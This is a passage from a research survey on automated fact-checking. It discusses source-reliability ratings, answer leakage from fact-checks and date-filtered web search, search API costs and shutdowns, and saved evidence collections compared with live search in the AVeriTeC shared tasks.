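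The experiments on conflicting sources suggest that the gain might be small because a model can rate a source correctly and still not use the rating. A written rule for using it can help. When Zhang and colleagues gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models a rule for weighing evidence, the effect of the observers' records on the models' choices grew by 39 and 47 points. A smaller Qwen model did not respond in this way. The rule made the two larger models rely more on the records, but that doesn't show that their answers became more accurate, and the study could not measure accuracy on claims that the evidence leaves open.

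A written profile of a publisher can be more specific than a single rating. For example, it can note that a newspaper is reliable on the weather but less so on its owner's business. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposes that a program write a short profile covering a publisher's ownership, leanings and factual record, and pass it to the reader or model along with the evidence. The paper comes with 6,709 such profiles from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run site that rates news outlets. Human evaluators found the profiles helpful both to people and to language models that answer from retrieved documents. Writing a profile takes extra searches, however, and there may be nothing to find about a new site.

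All of these remedies depend on somebody's judgement. Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard decide which outlets are reliable, and a checker that uses their ratings adopts their mistakes and leanings, usually without telling the user. People disagree about which websites are credible, and Wan and colleagues doubt that users will be comfortable with a model that makes the choice for them. The problem remains without the ratings, because the models already rank sources themselves, putting institutions first and larger-circulation newspapers above smaller ones.

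Schuster and colleagues object to any fixed ranking of sources. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but lobbyists can influence institutions, and on some subjects the people affected know more than the agency responsible for them. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which American readers judged reports about atomic submarines and found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A list that always puts newspapers above individuals would have ranked *Pravda* higher.

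## When does a web search return the answer instead of evidence?

A checker that searches the web for a well-known claim will often find that a journalist has already checked it. In daily use that is welcome. In a test it is leakage, because the search gives the checker the answer and the score overstates how well it would do on a claim that nobody has examined. An answer can leak in three ways:

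- Through a published fact-check of the same claim. MultiFC, the large collection of claims from fact-checking sites, includes the claim that Google Earth found an SOS from a woman stranded on a desert island. One of its evidence snippets comes from the site Truth Or Fiction and contains the words "The story is a hoax".
- Through a page written or updated after the claim. Suppose a test asks, as of November 2021, whether another state will join NATO before 2024. A page that mentions Finland's entry in 2023 settles the matter.
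- Through the document that the claim came from. If an annotator writes a claim by rewording a sentence in a research paper, a search for the claim may return that sentence.

### Why many false claims have no other evidence

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that published fact-checks are often the only pages that refute a false claim. Their main example is the claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Before the fact-check, nobody had a reason to publish a page saying that vaccine production doesn't kill sharks. PolitiFact refuted the claim by finding the false assumption behind it, that the vaccines used squalene harvested from sharks. A program that searches only for the words of the claim would not identify that assumption. Once PolitiFact has published its article,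 the same search returns the verdict.

To see how common this is, the researchers studied 100 false or misleading claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and worked out how the journalists had refuted each one. They set aside 25 that text alone could not settle, such as claims about doctored images. Of the other 75, the journalists had refuted only 20 (27%) with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49 (65%), they had to know what the claimant had relied on, such as a misread law or a satirical article. One claim gave illiteracy rates for women in Morocco. No comparable statistics existed, and the fact-checkers refuted the claim because it relied on a ten-year-old document from the US aid agency.

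Glockner and colleagues set two requirements for realistic test evidence. It must be sufficient for a person to justify the verdict, and it must be unleaked, meaning it contains nothing that existed only after someone had verified the claim. They examined ten datasets with real-world false claims and found none that met both requirements. Datasets that take their evidence from the fact-checking article are sufficient but leaked. Climate-FEVER is unleaked but insufficient, because its Wikipedia sentences often cover only part of a claim. MultiFC fails both requirements.

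The evidence in MultiFC came from Google searches. Glockner and colleagues looked for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for telltale phrases in the evidence for 16,244 false or misleading claims, and found leaks for 69.7% of them. They then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32, which suggests that nearly four fifths of all the claims had leaked evidence. Only five of the other 68 had evidence against any part of the claim.

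When the researchers trained the language model BERT on MultiFC's PolitiFact claims, it got 59% of verdicts right on test claims with detected leaks and 26% on the rest. It did almost as well when it saw only the evidence (51% against 52% overall), so it had mostly learned to recognise verdicts in snippets. The two groups have different mixes of labels, but a gap remained when the researchers gave the model the same claims with leaked and then with unleaked evidence.

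The argument is strongest for programs that search once using the claim's own words, as most checkers did in 2022. Schlichtkrull and colleagues partly answer it in AVeriTeC, which names the person or group that made each claim, so a checker can look for what the claimant was relying on. The 27% also comes from claims that two American organisations chose to check, and sorting them took judgement.

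### Finding the sentence behind the claim

On SciFact, the checker that Vladika and Matthes built scored an F1 of 82.7% with Google snippets and 82.8% with the evidence that annotators had marked. They attribute the Google result to leakage, because the claims in SciFact and PubMedQA come from sentences in biomedical papers and Google can find the original sentences.

They infer this from how the datasets were made, and the results on the other two benchmarks support the inference. Accuracy with Google came within one point of accuracy with the annotated evidence on SciFact and within three on PubMedQA, but fell 16 and 14 points short on HealthFC and CoVERT, whose claims come from ordinary internet users. Google's lead over PubMed on SciFact also came entirely from true claims, as one would expect if a snippet repeats the sentence that the claim restates. Their precision and recall figures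 imply that the checker recognised about 417 of the 456 true claims with Google and 331 with PubMed and BM25, while it caught about 102 of the 237 false claims with Google and 154 with PubMed.

Searching a dated copy doesn't prevent this kind of leak. The PubMed copy also held the abstracts, though the checker found the original sentences there less often. The copy lacked the body of each paper, where citation sentences usually appear and which Google can often search.

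A dated copy keeps out fact-checks and later news only if it is older than the claim. Vladika and Matthes used a May 2023 copy of Wikipedia, which is newer than the tweets in CoVERT, so it could include what editors wrote after the facts were known.

FEVER has the same fault as SciFact in another form. Its annotators wrote the claims by altering Wikipedia sentences, so a checker that searches Wikipedia is searching the text the claims came from. Glockner and colleagues cite the FEVER claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network. Wikipedia contains the fact that refutes it, because the annotator started with that fact and changed it. Wikipedia may not contain evidence about a rumour on social media. A high score on FEVER with Wikipedia therefore means that a checker can find and understand a sentence that is known to exist.

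### Limiting the search by date

The usual way to keep out later pages is to limit the search to pages no newer than the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave AVeriTeC's annotators a Google search bar with this limit and barred them from citing the fact-check that the claim came from. They call the protection approximate. Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong, and when the annotators couldn't find the claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later. In the development set, about 6% of the answers still came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

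El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how much gets past such limits. They used 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known, including the NATO question above. For each question, they ran 10 to 20 searches limited to pages from before the day it opened, and downloaded about 100 pages. The language model gpt-oss-120b judged whether each page contained later information and how much it revealed.

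| Measure | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one strong clue to the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer | 41% | 55% |

Leakage was more common for older questions, whose pages had more time to change after the questions opened. Of the pages Google returned, 46% contained later information for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

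The examples show why a date filter is hard to repair. The editors of a missile database first published in 2017 kept adding launches until 2023. The text of a 2016 article about North Korea contained no later information, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether war would break out by 2024. The page that mentioned Finland's entry into NATO gave 2020 as the date of its last update, so a program that checked that date would also have accepted it.

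These percentages would probably be lower for a claim checker, which typically reads about ten results instead of 100. The judge also matched human grades on only 76% of 134 pages, though most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

The researchers tested the effect of the leaks by having gpt-oss-120b forecast the outcomes of 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without search results, 0.242 with an average of 74 clean pages per question, and 0.108 with about five strongly leaking pages. Every question had at least one page that gave the answer, so the results show the effect at its largest. The clean pages brought almost no improvement, and someone relying on the date filter would have credited the gain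 from the leaks to the model's skill.

Checking what a page contains works much better than trusting its date. *OracleProto* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, filters out results that mention events after the cutoff, even scheduled ones. In an audit of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, GPT 6.1 Sol found 137 (1.37%) that contained a fact from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found none among 1,000 of the others. If leaks were spread evenly, a checker that read ten results per claim would see at least one leak for about 13% of claims, though the leaked fact might not be relevant to the claim.

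### Blocking the fact-checkers

Since a date filter lets some fact-checks through, many tests also block the sites that publish them. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses both defences for a checker that chooses what to search for and which pages to open. Its program drops search results that were published after the claim or whose date it can't establish, and applies the same rule when the checker tries to open a page. It also blocks 29 domains, including PolitiFact and Snopes, and nine address patterns such as "/fact-check", so the checker can still read a news agency's ordinary reporting but not its fact-checks.

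Dropping undated pages must remove some good evidence, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much. Lists of fact-checking sites are also never complete. Theirs omits Truth Or Fiction, which revealed the verdict on the Google Earth hoax. Other sites repeat fact-checkers' verdicts, too. In MultiFC, a Pinterest snippet describes the story that the singer Merle Haggard left his estate to an LGBT group as "Fake news". A fifth of the 11,267 MultiFC claims with detected leaks had leaks that only the phrase search caught, so filtering by web address alone would have missed them.

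*OpenFC* tested GPT-5.4 on 160 recent claims, with and without OpenAI's own search, which these filters did not cover. Without search, the model labelled 87% of the true claims "supported", and 62% of its "supported" verdicts were correct. With search, both figures were 100%. The model may well have found the published fact-checks from which all the claims were taken, but *OpenFC* did not investigate this.

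The web's lead over other sources in earlier comparisons may also come partly from searches that returned the answer. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Google came first on three benchmarks (AVeriTeC, LIAR and PubHealth), and professional fact-checkers had published verdicts on the claims in all three.

### The fact-checks left in AVeriTeC's 2024 test

Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that a date-format error in the 2024 AVeriTeC contest let pages published after the claim into the saved web collections for some of the last 1,215 test claims. Some of these pages were human fact-checks of the same claims. The error did not affect the first 1,000 test claims, so the organisers scored the two parts separately. The average score rose from 27% on the first part to 30% on the second, and the ranking of the teams hardly changed. The organisers concluded that the error had not greatly affected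 any group of teams, noting that SynApSe, which used Google instead of the saved pages, also did better on the second part.

Their scores for individual teams suggest a somewhat larger effect. Twelve of the teams that described their systems searched the saved collections. Their average rose from 34% to 39%, and none did worse. The three teams that used Google averaged 36% on both parts. Three teams are too few for a firm comparison, and they may have found fact-checks through their own searches. But the gain of about five points among the teams exposed to the error is consistent with leakage. The organisers have since rebuilt the collections with the correct dates and removed the fact-checks.

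### Claims newer than the model

A search filter cannot remove published verdicts that a language model memorised during training. To address this, *VeriTaS* adds 1,000 claims from professional fact-checking organisations every quarter. It treats only the latest quarter as generally suitable for a reliable test.

The benchmark rates each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (sound), and a checker's error is the average squared distance from that rating. Always answering 0, for "can't tell", gives an error of about 1. Without search, the models' average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before the end of their training data to more than 0.8 on later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. Scores on older benchmarks therefore probably overstate how well current models check claims, even when the search doesn't return the answer.

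Models that searched for pages dated before the claim did much better on the claims from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 cut its error from 0.45 to 0.18, and from 0.34 to 0.20 on false or misleading claims alone. This suggests that a strong model can refute many new falsehoods without reading a fact-check of them, which is more than Glockner and colleagues expected of the checkers of 2022. Leakage may still explain part of the gain, since El Lahib and colleagues showed that date limits let a lot of later information through.

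Fact-checkers rarely publish verdicts on true claims, so language models wrote most of the sound claims in *VeriTaS* by correcting false ones using the fact-checking articles. The date limit must also exclude those articles, because the corrected claims are based on them.

### Fact-checks in real use

Outside a test, hiding published fact-checks from a verification system would only make it perform worse. Glockner and colleagues call these fact-checks highly valuable and want programs to use them, and other researchers build systems that match new claims to ones already checked. When an old rumour returns, a journalist's article about it is usually better evidence than ten snippets on the same subject.

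The right test therefore depends on which claims a checker will face. A newsroom checking new rumours needs the score without leakage, because it measures performance on claims that nobody has yet checked. If a service answers readers' questions about familiar rumours, its test should keep existing fact-checks in the search results, which will produce a higher score.

A checker has to compare the date of the fact-check with the date of the claim. Among the 100 MultiFC claims that Glockner and colleagues read closely, five were false when people made them but later became accurate. An old fact-check would lead a checker to refute such a claim today, even though it is now true.

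## What do search quotas and prices prevent?

Quotas and prices rarely stop anyone from searching the web for a few hundred claims, but they start to matter when a test has thousands of claims or a checker sends several queries for each one. When a company closes its search service, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it.

In the largest comparison of sources, Stammbach and colleagues searched for only the first 2,000 of the 19,998 claims in FEVER's development set, because Google's search API accepted 100 free queries a day. At one query per claim, those 2,000 take 20 days, the whole set would have taken 200, and the 5,850 claims in their six sets take 59.

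The smaller sample probably didn't bias the results, because when Stammbach and colleagues ran all 19,998 claims against their three stored sources, the accuracies were nearly identical to those on the first 2,000. But it did make Google's score less precise. Running every claim through Google would have cut the margin of error from about 2 points to about 0.6, enough to show whether Wikipedia's narrow lead over Google on FEVER was real.

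Paying Google would have raised the quota to 10,000 queries a day, at $5 per 1,000 queries beyond the free ones. At that rate, searching for the whole development set would cost about $100 and take two days, and searching for the 5,850 claims would cost about $29 and take less than a day. Stammbach and colleagues mention only the daily limit, so it's unclear whether they considered paying.

### How many searches a claim takes

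Many newer checkers search more than once per claim. For *FIRE* (2024), Xie, Xing and colleagues ran several checkers on the same 559 short claims, paying about $0.00105 per search. The number of searches can be worked out from the search costs they published. FacTool, which has a language model write several questions about a claim and searches for all of them, cost $3.67, or about 6.3 searches per claim. SAFE cost $2.93, which matches its five searches per fact.

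The program FIRE lets the model choose after each step whether to give a verdict or search again. It spent $0.60 on searches with GPT-4o and $0.20 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Since $0.20 pays for about one search for every three claims, GPT-4o-mini must have judged at least two thirds of the claims from memory.

The table applies these rates to FEVER's development set on Google's terms.

| Checker | Searches per claim | Total searches | Days on the free quota | Days at 10,000 a day | Price |
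|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE with GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 6,800 | 68 | 1 | $34 |
| One query per claim | 1 | 19,998 | 200 | 2 | $100 |
| SAFE | 5 | 99,990 | 1,000 | 10 | $500 |
| FacTool | 6.25 | 125,000 | 1,250 | 13 | $625 |

Long answers use up a quota even faster. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh et al., 2025) reports that VeriScore finds 23 claims in an average answer of 14 sentences and runs one search for each, so the free quota covers four such answers a day. SAFE would need 115 searches for an answer with 23 facts, which is more than the free quota allows in a day.

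Cutting the number of searches can do little harm on familiar subjects. In Xie and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, FIRE, which searches less than SAFE, caught about as many false claims on two of the three data sets. On the third, FacTool-QA, FIRE caught 59% of the 56 false claims and SAFE caught 79%. Forcing FIRE to search at least once per claim nearly doubled its search bill on a separate set of 631 claims, from $0.44 to $0.83, without improving the verdicts. But these claims come from chatbots' answers to general questions, and many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so recent rumours would be a harder test.

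Other experiments also found little need for repeated searching. Usmanova and colleagues let a model request a second round of retrieval, which it did for only 16 of 63 AVeriTeC claims and 17 of 55 ClimateCheck claims. The extra round helped on AVeriTeC, but on ClimateCheck correct verdicts fell from 33 to 31. The model searched stored documents, so the second round added no search fees. *Look It Up* (2025), which tested the search tools built into commercial models, found that a single search often gives the best return for its cost on questions with stable answers. On fast-changing subjects, several searches in a row often meant that the model had written a poor query.

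A checker can also save money by searching for whole sentences instead of single claims. Rajendhran and colleagues cut the search bill by 39% this way, but their searches returned only 17% of the pages that VeriScore found. For about 60% of claims, the two sets of results shared at least one page. Their checker gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of claims, compared with 72% when it used evidence gathered claim by claim, although the two figures come from partly different test data.

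### When the model costs more than the search

For a checker that uses a cheap model, most of the money goes on search. On the 559 claims, SAFE's searches cost $2.93 and GPT-4o-mini cost $0.43. With GPT-4o, the model cost $6.34, more than twice as much as the searches. Xie and colleagues bought these searches cheaply from Serper. At Google's own price, they would have cost about $14, more than either model. FIRE spent $145.66 on OpenAI's o1-preview and only $0.80 on searches for the 631 claims.

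Some companies sell the model and the search together. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports a cost of about $3 per 100 claims for GPT-4o with built-in web search and about $1 for its own pipeline of small models. At $3 per 100 claims, checking FEVER's development set would cost about $600.

Delay matters more in training than in a one-off test, because a checker may have to score each answer a model writes before the model can learn from it. VeriScore takes over 100 seconds per answer, with 21 spent on searching and 83 on running language models, so an instant search engine would still leave four fifths of the wait. Most of the delay comes from doing the steps one after another. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) sent the searches and model requests in parallel and cut the time from two minutes to under five seconds.

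A training run that checks 100,000 answers with 23 searches each would need 2.3 million searches. Google's daily cap would spread these over 230 days, regardless of budget. They would cost $11,500 at $5 per 1,000, or about $2,400 at Serper's price. A service that accepts 50 queries a second could answer them all in 13 hours, so price would then be the main obstacle.

### What a stored copy costs

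A stored source has the opposite cost structure. The team pays once for disk space and indexing, and each further search costs almost nothing.

The text takes up little space. The 5.4 million Wikipedia introductions that Stammbach and colleagues searched average 102 words. At about six bytes a word, they total 3.3 gigabytes. The 76.5 million abstracts take up about 82 gigabytes and the newspaper articles about 17. Dense retrieval needs more space because the program stores a list of numbers for every document. With 768 four-byte numbers per document, a common size, the lists take up about 17 gigabytes for the introductions and 235 for the abstracts. A graphics processor needs some time to compute the lists, but only has to do so once. The main obstacle to storing the abstracts and newspaper articles is getting permission to copy them.

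The difference in cost affects which source researchers choose. *FactAlign*, for example, switched from Google to Wikipedia because of its budget.

Storing the web would cost far more than storing the abstracts. Brave's *Alternatives to the Google Search API* puts the company's index at more than 40 billion pages. If those pages averaged 544 words, like the English pages in Hu and colleagues' data, their text alone would fill about 130 terabytes, some 1,600 times as much as the abstracts. The index's owner also has to keep revisiting the pages, which probably costs more than storing them. A research group can instead save the search results for its own test claims, as AVeriTeC's organisers did.

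### Who still sells web search

Microsoft and Google have both moved away from selling plain search results. Microsoft retired its Bing Search and Bing Custom Search APIs on August 11, 2025. Google has closed its Custom Search JSON API to new customers and will end it on January 1, 2027. Existing customers could each still send 2,700 free queries between December 5, 2026 and the end of the year. That is enough to repeat Stammbach and colleagues' 2,000 FEVER searches, but not their searches for all six sets.

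Google's *Custom Search JSON API Additional Terms of Service* have long allowed the company to change its fees with 90 days' notice and to offer the service without a free quota.

As a replacement, Google recommends Vertex AI Search to customers who need no more than 50 domains. That could suit a checker with a short list of approved sites, but Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMpedia* searched 133 websites, which would exceed the limit. Heise reports in *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* that the separate product for searching the whole web has no public price, and it expects the change to hurt educational institutions and non-profit organisations in particular.

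Brave sells results from its own index at $5 per 1,000 queries, the same price as Google's old service. It accepts 50 queries a second, enough to search once for every claim in FEVER's development set in under seven minutes. A $5 monthly credit covers 1,000 queries, about a third of Google's free quota. Brave's results differ from Google's, as the company points out, so a team that switches from Google to Brave can't tell whether a change in its scores comes from the checker or the search engine. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) avoids this by giving every model the same Brave search tool. The best model in that test, Gemini 3 Pro, searched less often on average than the other top models.

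Companies also sell written answers instead of search results. Brave charges $4 per 1,000 searches plus $5 per million tokens for an answer with its sources, and Vertex AI Search offers conversational answers. These services are convenient for apps but awkward for research on evidence sources. In the notation used earlier, a researcher needs to change B while keeping the retrieval function b and the verdict function y fixed, but the service handles both retrieval and interpretation, using a model that the company can replace at any time. The researcher also can't remove a leaked fact-check from the evidence before the model reads it. For subjects that change quickly, *Look It Up* recommends that developers supply information through outside tools instead of relying on a model's built-in search.

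### Results scraped from Google

Resellers offer the closest substitute for Google's old service. They use programs to search Google and copy the results page, then sell its contents as structured data. Serper charges about $1 per 1,000 searches, a fifth of Google's price. SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE use Google results from such services.

Google has sued at least one reseller of its search results, SerpApi. Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), announced the lawsuit on December 19, 2025, in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*. She accused SerpApi of getting around security measures that protect other people's copyrighted content in the search results. Google sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that bans breaking such protections.

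Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has dismissed Google's scraping suit against SerpApi twice. On July 20, 2026, she dismissed every claim because Google's anti-bot system doesn't protect copyrighted work in the way the law requires (PPC Land, 2026). She rejected some claims permanently and let Google rewrite others. She dismissed Google's revised complaint on November 9, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google has until November 30 to amend it again or lose the case for good.

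*Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) stresses that the judge found Google hadn't alleged enough facts to support its claims, and did not rule scraping lawful. SerpApi also faces a lawsuit from Reddit, which sued it, the AI search company Perplexity and others in the autumn of 2025 over Reddit posts that SerpApi had copied from Google's results (Masnick, 2026).

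Technical blocks may be a more immediate risk to researchers than legal action. Schwartz notes that Google seems to be keeping out many scrapers without the courts' help, so researchers who buy search results from a reseller could lose their search tool halfway through an experiment.

### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Since August 2025, researchers have been unable to rerun experiments that relied on Microsoft's search APIs in their original form. The same will be true in January of the Google experiments by Stammbach and colleagues and by Vladika and Matthes. Rerunning the Google experiments before then would return different evidence, but it could still show whether Google's lead on everyday claims has lasted. After the shutdown, reruns would need another search engine, which could also change the results.

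The researchers could have prevented most of this loss by saving the snippets. Stammbach and colleagues' 5,850 queries returned at most 58,500 snippets. At 37 words each, the average in Hu and colleagues' data, these would take up about 13 megabytes. Saved snippets would let others test new verdict models on the same evidence without sending any queries, but not new search methods.

A company with its own index doesn't depend on these services. It can run as many queries per claim as it likes, pay only its own running costs, and keep an old version of the index for fair comparisons. Outside researchers can test the search service such a company sells, but they can't separate the effect of the index from that of the ranking.

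In September 2025, US judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, Fortune (2025) reported. He called the size of Google's index a "key competitive advantage" over small search engines such as DuckDuckGo and new AI companies. Google had said it would appeal the 2024 finding behind the order, and Fortune expected the case to run into 2026 or 2027. The order would help researchers only indirectly, if a competitor used the data to build a better search engine and sold access to it. Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, is available to researchers now, but heise considers it less current and less complete than Google's index.

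## Can a saved copy of web results replace live search?

A saved copy of web results can replace live search for testing a claim checker, and the limited evidence suggests this changes scores only slightly. It can't replace live search in daily use, because researchers build each collection around a claim that someone has already checked.

### How AVeriTeC's organisers built their collection

The first AVeriTeC checker sent its queries to Google's paid search API, which made the checker prohibitively expensive, according to Schlichtkrull and colleagues. For the 2024 contest, they ran the searches themselves, saved the pages and gave every team the same collection for each claim, called a "knowledge store". Teams could search the collection, use their own search engine, or combine the two.

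The organisers used 13 kinds of search query and had GPT-3.5 write many of them.

| Starting point | Kinds of query | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | 4 | Questions about the claim, background on the people and places in it, its origin (a satire site, for example), the names it mentions |
| An altered claim | 2 | Other events involving the same names, or the same event with one city swapped for another |
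| The annotators' work | 7 | The annotators' questions and answers, rewordings of them, and text or questions based on the pages they cited |

The queries from altered claims are distractors. They bring in pages that look plausible but don't help, as a real search would.

One AVeriTeC claim reads "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years." The annotators asked what the country's total emissions were in 2007 and found the answer, 7,371 million metric tons. If the organisers search for that figure, Google will probably return pages that quote it. A real checker starts with only the claim, so it can't search for a figure it hasn't found. Schlichtkrull and colleagues say they needed the annotators' work to make sure the collection included good evidence, which suggests that queries based on the claim alone often missed it.

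For each query, the organisers limited Google to pages from before the claim and kept every address on the first page of results. They added the pages the annotators had cited, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest. Medical papers from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information appear most often, followed by Wikipedia, Quora, the New York Times and CNN.

Collecting the average of 955 pages per claim takes at least 96 queries at ten results per query. That comes to about 550,000 queries for all 5,783 claims, or roughly $2,800 at Google's list price. A research group could pay that once, but not for every new version of its search method, and the total cost would multiply across the contest's 21 teams.

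### Google against the collection in 2024

The 2024 contest counted a claim as correct only if the checker gave the right verdict and its evidence scored at least 0.25 for similarity to the annotators' evidence. Most teams submitted their evidence as questions and answers, and an automatic measure called METEOR compared their wording with that of the annotators.

The organisers compare systems from 15 teams, of which three relied on Google and 12 on the saved collection. The table shows the three Google teams, the organisers' baseline and three teams that used the saved collection and gave their verdicts with GPT-4o.

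| Team | Evidence source | Verdict model | Evidence items per claim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA_MAI (winner) | Saved collection | GPT-4o | 9.3 | 63% |
| CTU AIC | Saved collection | GPT-4o | 9.9 | 50% |
| Papelo | Google | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 48% |
| SynApSe | Google | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B | 4.3 | 42% |
| arioriAveri | Saved collection | GPT-4o | 9.0 | 39% |
| KnowComp | Google | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 2.6 | 18% |
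| Baseline | Saved collection | BERT | 3.0 | 11% |

The winner's 15-point lead over Papelo is weak evidence that the collection works better than live search, because the three GPT-4o teams that shared the collection were 24 points apart, and the two best Google teams fall inside that range. How a team wrote its questions and picked its passages clearly mattered a great deal. KnowComp's low score probably has more to do with its small model and its short evidence lists, which the scoring penalised.

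Papelo also made a choice unrelated to Google, barring its verdict model from answering "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence" because the model gave those answers too often. About one in seven test claims has one of these labels, so Papelo could not label those claims correctly. On the first 1,000 test claims, which had no leaked fact-checks in their collections, Papelo scored 49% and would have come fourth instead of fifth.

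The teams with the collection could rank every passage by any method, as often as they liked, but the saved pages might not contain an answer to a question the organisers hadn't searched for. The Google teams could search for anything, but they saw only the pages Google returned, which might not include the annotators' pages.

The scoring also probably favoured the collection, because it rewarded evidence worded like the annotators' answers, which the organisers had used to find pages. Members of the competing teams rated 278 samples of submitted evidence by hand. They judged that 36% covered little or none of the annotators' evidence, but that 71% were mostly or entirely relevant to the claim. A checker can evidently lose marks for good evidence that differs from the annotators'.

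The automatic score barely correlated with the human ratings. In one case, a checker confirmed a claim that newly qualified teachers in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018. The annotators had found £23,720 for 2018, but the checker's evidence still scored highly because its wording was so similar to theirs. In another case, the human rater gave full marks in every category to a checker's evidence on press freedom in China, but the automatic score was low because the annotators had written a much shorter answer.

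### One system on both sources

The organisers' baseline provides the cleanest comparison. The 2023 version searched Google live, and the 2024 version follows it closely but ranks sentences from the saved collection instead. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that the two perform similarly on the development claims and on both sets of test claims.

This evidence is reassuring but weak. A checker that scores 11% gets very little right with either source, so it could hardly show a difference between them. No published study seems to have run a strong checker on both.

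*ClaimCheck* allows a comparison between two strong systems, one using live search and the other a saved collection, though they also differ in design. Its program searches Google live through Serper, keeps only pages from before the claim, and has a small model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, summarise each article. The model can then trigger another search if something is missing. On the 500 development claims, ClaimCheck got 76.4% of the verdicts right. HerO, the runner-up in the 2024 contest, got 75.2% with the saved collection and a model with 70 billion parameters. The gap is six claims, far too small to rank the two sources.

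Three other systems in the comparison use GPT-4o. InFact, the 2024 winner, got 72.4% with the saved collection, while PASS-FC and DEFAME got 72.0% and 70.5% with live search. These figures cover only the verdicts, not the evidence, so the saved collection loses the advantage it has in the contest scoring. Such close results would be a coincidence if live search were much better or much worse than the saved pages.

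Other choices affected accuracy far more than the source did. In a test on 100 claims, switching off the Qwen model's step-by-step reasoning cut *ClaimCheck*'s accuracy from 75% to 54%.

There are two reasons to be careful with the near tie. First, a date limit on live search lets some later pages through, so the live systems may have used evidence that the saved collection excludes. Second, inconsistent labels may hide the advantage of a better source. *ClaimCheck* suggests that they may cap accuracy near 80%, and gives the example of two claims from October 2020. Annotators labelled "Joe Biden wants to ban fracking" as refuted, but labelled a claim that Biden *said* he wanted to ban it as conflicting evidence.

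### Open models against the clock

In 2025 the organisers allowed only models with public weights and gave each system one GPU and an average of one minute per claim. They also replaced METEOR with Ev2R, an evidence score in which a language model splits the annotators' evidence into individual facts and judges how many of them the checker's evidence covers. Ev2R handles paraphrase better than METEOR, but evidence that checks the claim in a different way still scores badly because it is compared with the annotators' facts.

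CTU AIC won the second AVeriTeC shared task with a score of 33% (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). The previous year's 63% came from a different scoring method, different claims and much larger models, so the drop doesn't mean that checkers got worse. Under the old measure, the winner would have placed fifth of the seven entries on the leaderboard.

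The time limit made the saved collection more useful because teams could prepare the pages in advance. The runner-up indexed the pages and used a language model to condense them into paragraphs (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*). The runner-up's system then took 29 seconds per claim, and the winner's took 54. The rules did not let teams tailor their prepared indexes to the claim being checked. A live checker has to download and read its pages after the claim arrives. *ClaimCheck* took 66 seconds per claim on a more powerful processor, so it would have missed the limit.

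The saved pages also allowed controlled experiments. With live search, part of any difference between two runs could come from Google returning different pages. Yoon and colleagues tried 15 ways of picking evidence from the same saved pages. Ten whole pages per claim covered 52% of the annotators' facts, compared with 37% for ten single sentences. Ullrich and Drchal, who built the winning system, kept the retrieved text fixed and changed only the language model. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion all scored between 39% and 42% on the development claims.

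### Empty pages in the 2026 collection

The 2026 contest moved to claims that combine text with images, such as a photograph with a false caption. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, built the collection in much the same way, with queries based on the claim and the annotators' questions and answers, plus distractors. They blocked fact-checking sites this time and also ran each claim's images through a reverse image search, which finds web pages that show the same or a similar picture.

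Many of the addresses led to nothing usable. The scraper got valid text from 1.12 million (62%) of the about 1.81 million addresses found by text search, and from 83% of the about 25,600 found by reverse image search. Some sites required a login, which left empty entries in the collection. Other entries contained only menus, page footers or cookie notices.

All of the teams in the final round built on this collection. HUMANE, which won with 54.5%, downloaded the pages again with an automated web browser and got 24% more text about the written part of the claims and 16% more about the images. But ADA-AGGR, which used the collection as it was, scored 53.7%, three claims fewer out of 352. The two teams used different models, so the result doesn't show how much the extra text helped. CTU AIC added pages from a live image search with Google Lens and came third with 34.7%. The baseline scored 11.4%.

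### Why do cited pages go missing?

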